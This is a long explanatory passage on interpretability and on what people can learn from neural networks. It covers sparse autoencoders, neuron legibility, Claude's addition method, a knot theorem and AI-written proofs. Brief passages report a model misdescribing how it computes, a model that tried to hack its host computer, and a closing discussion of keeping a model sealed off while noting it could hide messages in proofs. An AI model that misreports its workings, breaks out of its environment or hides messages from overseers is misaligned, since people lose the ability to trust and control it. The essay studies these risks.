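A readable copy can work differently from the network. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) recommended copying what a network does instead of trying to understand its individual hidden units. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a decision tree on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's answers.

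Each question in Frosst and Hinton's tree is a weighted sum of all the picture's pixels, which the tree turns into a probability of branching right. After eight questions, the picture reaches one of 256 endpoints, each with a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. Frosst and Hinton used only the most likely endpoint. Averaging over all the endpoints would have been slightly more accurate, but then the explanation would have included every question in the tree.

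They also tried the method on letters of the alphabet, described by simple measurements, and on predicting the outcome of Connect Four games from the board position.

| Task | Network | Tree copied from the network | Tree trained directly on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Letters | 95.9% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Connect Four | not reported | 80.60% | 78.63% |

If we treat the tree as the learner, copying the network closed 49% of the gap between them on digits and 17% on letters. After copying, the digit tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

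These copies did better than the same kind of model trained directly on the data, which Eshbaugh's linear copy of a network that predicted insurance costs did not. A network's answers contain more information than the labels do. If a badly written 3 looks a bit like an 8, its label is just "3", but the network may give some probability to 8, and the tree can learn from this that the two shapes are similar.

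The tree is easier to explain than the network, but nobody could use it by hand. Each picture has 784 pixels, so answering eight questions means multiplying more than 6,000 numbers by their weights. But a person can look at the weights as an image. One question near the bottom of a smaller tree checks for ink in the two places where strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first question separates games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton present this distinction as something people can learn about the game. It is short enough to remember, but they don't report whether it helped anyone play better.

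### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neither approach extends easily to a large language model, which does too many things for one algorithm or one tree to describe. Researchers have mostly tried to split such models into parts they can name. Neurons were the obvious parts to try, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2022) reported that clean matches between neurons and concepts seemed rare in large language models.

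The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120° apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 along its direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the network can discard the negative readings. If two features are active together, their readings drop to 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together, but it means that each neuron helps represent several features.

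A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the calculation in two steps:

features = σ(W₁ × activations + b₁)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a fixed rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while using few features at a time. In the main experiment of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoder rewrote 512 activations as 4,096 features, with at most 64 active at once. People or language models then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

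To find out how much this rewriting loses, researchers put the rebuilt activations into the language model in place of the originals and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer set to zero − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with the layer set to zero − original loss)

This measure can make a poor copy look good. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 when researchers set one layer to zero and to 2.4 when they insert the autoencoder. The loss recovered is 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%. But setting a layer to zero wrecks the model, so almost any replacement scores well. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can also be equivalent to undoing a great deal of training, because each further reduction in loss takes much more computing power than the last.

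Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore expressed the damage as lost computing power. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Researchers following a calculation through several layers would have to insert several autoencoders, which could make the damage worse. Leo Gao, another researcher, and Nanda both agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers, but Nanda added that converting a loss into computing power reliably is hard.

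Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders then faded. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams produced different lists of features for the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The blog post *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives on AxBench, a set of tests for such methods. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems.

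A list of features can still help someone make a discovery, and *Position* (2025) recommends using it that way. For example, Goodfire's blood test for Alzheimer's didn't depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

By 2026, some researchers had gone back to studying neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) simplified the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by switching off its least active neurons. In each layer, this model sends a token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

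That looks far better than Bushnaq's figure, especially since it involved every layer at once. But a few percent of loss can also represent a lot of computing power, and the procedures differ. An autoencoder replaces the activations with an approximation, while Tigges and colleagues left the strongest neurons unchanged. Their result therefore shows how many neurons an explanation would have to cover, but not how much competence would survive if people explained them.

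### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

In 2025, Olah's team at Anthropic published a detailed study of the calculations inside its Claude models. Olah told TIME that the aim was to find "the algorithms that are embedded in these models". One of these algorithms adds two numbers.

The Claude model added numbers by two routes at the same time. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. Someone adding 36 and 59 this way might estimate that the answer is between 88 and 97, and work out that it must end in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Only 95 fits both. The exact route amounts to addition modulo 10, a smaller version of the task that Nanda's network learned.

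However, when asked how it had done a sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add. It misdescribed its own method in the same way that some human experts misdescribe how they make judgements.

A pupil who believed the model's explanation would still learn a method that works, because carrying the one gives the right answer. The problem is more serious if a model has learned something that people don't know. When asked to explain its answers, it might give the textbook account of the subject while relying on something that isn't in any textbook. For addition, the researchers could learn the model's actual method only by looking inside it. People can use that method too, by estimating a total and checking its last digit in their heads, but it doesn't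 let them do anything new.

### The dispute over legible neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked with Olah at OpenAI, argued that neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the image network InceptionV1, the source of the best-known evidence for superposition. One famous neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both share.

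Another well-known example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought this stored the car for later layers to retrieve, but Cammarata now says that no later layer retrieves it. He blames the muddled neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on faults in the network's design and on weak tools. When he trained a version with newer design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than muddled ones, which counts against Olah's explanation for the dip in his curve.

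Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do several jobs have grown from one job into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns against taking his estimate too literally, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

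*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons to which he can give a main job. Hilton is talking about a model's workings. *Media Monitor* doesn't give the unit for his figure, but he probably means the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can explain from beginning to end. These two measures can differ greatly, as the addition network shows. Someone could label 433 of its 512 neurons, or 85%, with a frequency, such as "responds to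 frequency 14". A reader who had only those labels would know that the network does something repetitive, but not how it adds.

Potts's complaint is a fair comment on the original essay, which was presented as a working hypothesis. More evidence was published in November, some of it from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that facts are spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, though most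 of the neurons involved have some connection with the fact.

There are also many neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Goodfire test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one label per second, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take nearly 80 hours. inneratom-ai also reports that the model Goodfire tested needs about 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes a block that Goodfire had left untouched.

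### Labels, predictions and skills

A label is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the descriptions. The guessed values reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neurons off.

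These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to the *Titanic*, almost any description that mentions ships will pick out the right passage. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests a harder test of whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post also proposes testing on unusual material, such as nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn on the spot, because the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet.

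Predicting what a neuron does is also much easier than predicting what a whole model does. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment on Claude Mythos, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code that were active at those moments. Blocking these features, which seemed an obvious remedy, made the model more aggressive. The features were apparently labelled correctly, but the model had been using them to recognise risks and hold back. To predict the result, the researchers would have needed to know how the rest of the model used the features.

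Controlling a model doesn't require such a complete account. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could still be useful for checking and correcting models, which Olah had ranked above microscopes.

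Describing a network is different from giving a person a new skill. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions on a language model, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that a human reader had learned anything about the world. A description that mentions the *Titanic* or John the Ripper makes sense only to someone who has heard of them. If Cammarata is right that most neurons represent things people can easily name, any knowledge in a model that people lack must lie mostly in how the model combines familiar concepts, or in the few neurons that nobody can describe yet.

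Reading the combinations is harder than naming the concepts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that even perfectly clear features have to share a limited number of channels between layers, so two features that never occur together can have a strong connection. A reader could easily mistake this connection for a rule the model had learned. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Anthropic had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

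## Mathematics: a theorem suggested by a network and proofs written by models

Someone who finds a rule in a network's connections may have misread the network, or the rule itself may be false. In mathematics, people can establish that a rule is true by proving it. Mathematicians have learned from machines in two ways. In 2021 a small network helped them guess a theorem, which they then proved themselves. In 2026 language models wrote complete proofs, and mathematicians began reading them.

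### A pattern in knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two knots count as the same if someone could bend one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that bending can't change. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, which gives the space around many knots a definite shape and volume.

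Nobody seems to have known of a direct link between the signature and this geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It had three hidden layers of 300 units and was right 78% of the time, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021).
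2. They measured how strongly each input affected the prediction. Three inputs stood out, and together they describe the *cusp*, the boundary of a thin tube around the knot.
3. They trained a second network on those three inputs alone. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result decisive evidence that almost all the information about the signature is in the shape of the cusp.
4. The mathematicians on the team combined the three inputs into one number, the *natural slope*.

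If λ is the length of one path around the cusp, and a second path runs a distance a along the first and b across it, then

slope = λ × a / (a² + b²)

With λ = 20, a = 1 and b = 2, the slope is 20 / 5 = 4. When the team plotted slope against signature, a knot's slope was roughly twice its signature, so this invented knot should have a signature of about 2.

The first conjecture was that the difference between the two sides is never large compared with the knot's volume:

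|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Large collections of knots supported this, but it is false, and the team managed to construct knots that break it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

The new quantity r, the injectivity radius, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Halving r makes the permitted difference eight times as large. If r stays above some fixed value, the right-hand side is at most a constant times the volume, so the first conjecture holds for those knots. The knots that violate it must therefore have smaller and smaller values of r. They were presumably rare in the data, in which case testing more knots like those in the data wouldn't have exposed the error.

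### How much the network contributed

A later critique argued that the network played a small role in the knot theorem and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. It also objected to the claim that the network guided human intuition, because such a network mostly shows that many possible conjectures are false and a few may be worth studying.

The first objection is plausible. A weighted sum of the inputs couldn't have produced the slope formula, which involves a ratio, but neither did the network. The network pointed to three inputs, and a statistician who ranked every input by its relationship to the signature might well have picked the same three. People supplied the formula, the counterexamples and the proof. Goodfire got about as much from Pleiades, which led it to look at the length of DNA fragments. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023)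 likewise considers networks most useful for intuitive work, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie.

Once the theorem was proved, nobody needed the network. The theorem holds for every hyperbolic knot, but it only limits how far the signature can be from half the slope. The network predicted the signature's exact value and was wrong on 22% of its test cases.

### Proofs as output

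On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Because the proofs are written out, people can read and check them, and use the theorems, without looking inside the model or running it.

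About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. This leaves people with much less to verify, but they still have to make sure that the code proves the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the manuscript's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

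Someone who knows Lean can spot the Fermat mistake in two lines, but other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

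### Rebuilding the faster multiplication method

One of the October manuscripts was about how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a large matrix, and then to blocks within those blocks, takes about n^2.81 steps, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.371. OpenAI's model proved that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible.

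The model's proof showed that such methods exist without constructing one. Three weeks after the release, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result and supplied an algorithm. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave another constructive proof, which starts from a single lemma in OpenAI's manuscript.

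The idea behind it is simple enough to show with polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z. Suppose we want to multiply A by each of P₁, P₂ and P₃. We can do it with two multiplications instead of three:

A × (P₁ − zP₂) and A × (P₂ − zP₃)

Multiplying the second result by z only shifts its coefficients by one place. Adding the first result then cancels the terms with P₂ and leaves AP₁ − z²AP₃. If AP₁ is short enough, all its coefficients come before the first coefficient of z²AP₃, so we can read off AP₁. The first result then gives AP₂, and the second gives AP₃.

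This saves nothing yet, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials we started with. But in a longer chain, a gap of zeros opens up between the two terms that remain. Pass fits part of another product into the gap, so that c multiplications give c + 2 results. Repeating this in many variables and converting the result to matrices gives exponents as close as we like to

1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

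With c = 10 this is 2.367, which already beats the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Within about a month, specialists understood the method well enough to rebuild it with simpler tools. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam went further, extending the result to other number systems and showing that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4. Pass notes that the algorithm has enormous hidden constants, which make it useless in practice, so the only gain is in understanding. This was also a favourable case for transferring knowledge, because experts had worked on the problem for decades and the new method turned out to rest on a short piece of algebra.

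### Proofs that are still opaque

On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4. According to Maier, it runs to 111 pages and depends on companion papers. The proof is by contradiction. If a better method existed, people could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows.

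*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found a second result in the paper that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. To limit how small the network could get, the model had solved a separate problem about Boolean circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, because every step was on paper but the people who published it didn't know that this part mattered.

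The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately, was harder to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found many passages unclear and citations irrelevant, and called the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. The language model Astra pieced together what one component was supposed to do from claims scattered through the manuscript. Her messages give only a first impression, written on the day of the release, but a leading expert needed a deployed model to begin understanding a proof that was already explicit.

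Some proofs are also too long to read. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second would take about 600 eight-hour days. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he expects that understanding the recent solutions may take years.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that models will soon write proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not people can read them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with the originals. Separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled Euclid in which earlier results they cited, and AI and human proofs were more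 likely to diverge on complex propositions.

Developers could also reward models for writing readable proofs. This would be safer in mathematics than in most subjects, because a model that learned to write convincing but false proofs would still have them rejected by the proof checker.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them, and that the committee doesn't want talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

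Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and say reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

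The rule is an unusual attempt to test whether a person has gained the knowledge. It is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse a talk and nobody asks questions during a recording. Even a good talk would show only that the author understands this proof, not that they could find another.

### Results, methods and the ability to find more

A mathematician can gain three things from a machine's proof: the result, the method, and some of the ability to find further results. The result transfers completely, since anyone can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Methods have transferred in some cases, as Pass's work shows. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a paper in which Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues solved an old problem about finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely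 from Astra, and that their own work was verifying those ideas and then simplifying the argument.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 problem families for reusable methods. In one case, a lemma from a proof about circuits three layers deep led to a new theorem about circuits of any fixed depth. Xie found many established methods applied in new settings but no new theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics. An AI did most of the reading, so the survey is weaker evidence that people can absorb the methods by themselves.

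There is much less evidence that the ability to find proofs has transferred to humans. Nobody seems to have tested whether mathematicians who study the model's proofs get better at solving other problems. The model at least partly solved about 9% of the problems it tried, at a computing cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result. The roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve would make a good test if two groups tried them without AI and only one group had studied the proofs.

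The manuscripts do little to help such students learn how to search. A finished proof leaves out the ideas that didn't work, which are much of what an experienced mathematician knows. Only ten of the manuscripts came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. Collins wanted physicists to report how many attempts a measurement had taken, and a record of failed attempts would be just as useful here.

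How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always by-products. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can do without that understanding.

### Checked proofs from a closed model

A laboratory could keep a powerful model sealed off, have it try to prove statements that people have chosen, and release only the proofs that pass an independent checker, which would reject any invalid proof the model presented as valid. Strictly speaking, this is still deployment, but it offers much of the safety that microscope AI is meant to provide and takes far less work, because nobody has to interpret the model's internals.

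Some risks remain. A Lean file is a computer program, and when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) in case it deleted his files. A model could also hide a message in a long proof, since there are many ways to prove the same theorem. Even true theorems can do harm, and Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break encryption that people now rely on. The laboratory must still train and run a powerful model, which may have goals of its own.

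The strictest laboratory would check each proof, delete it and announce only that the theorem is true. The model would then have almost no way to influence anyone, but under this policy Pass would have had no lemma to start from. To learn more from a proof, people have to read more of the model's output.

Outside mathematics, a check this good is rare. People can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. They can also prove that a program meets a written specification, though the proof is useful only if the specification describes what they want. Most scientific claims need an experiment. Delavari's group could check its findings about retinas by measuring more photographs, but a claim that a drug is safe for twenty years takes twenty years to confirm. People may have no way to test a model's advice on preventing a war or running an economy except by following it.
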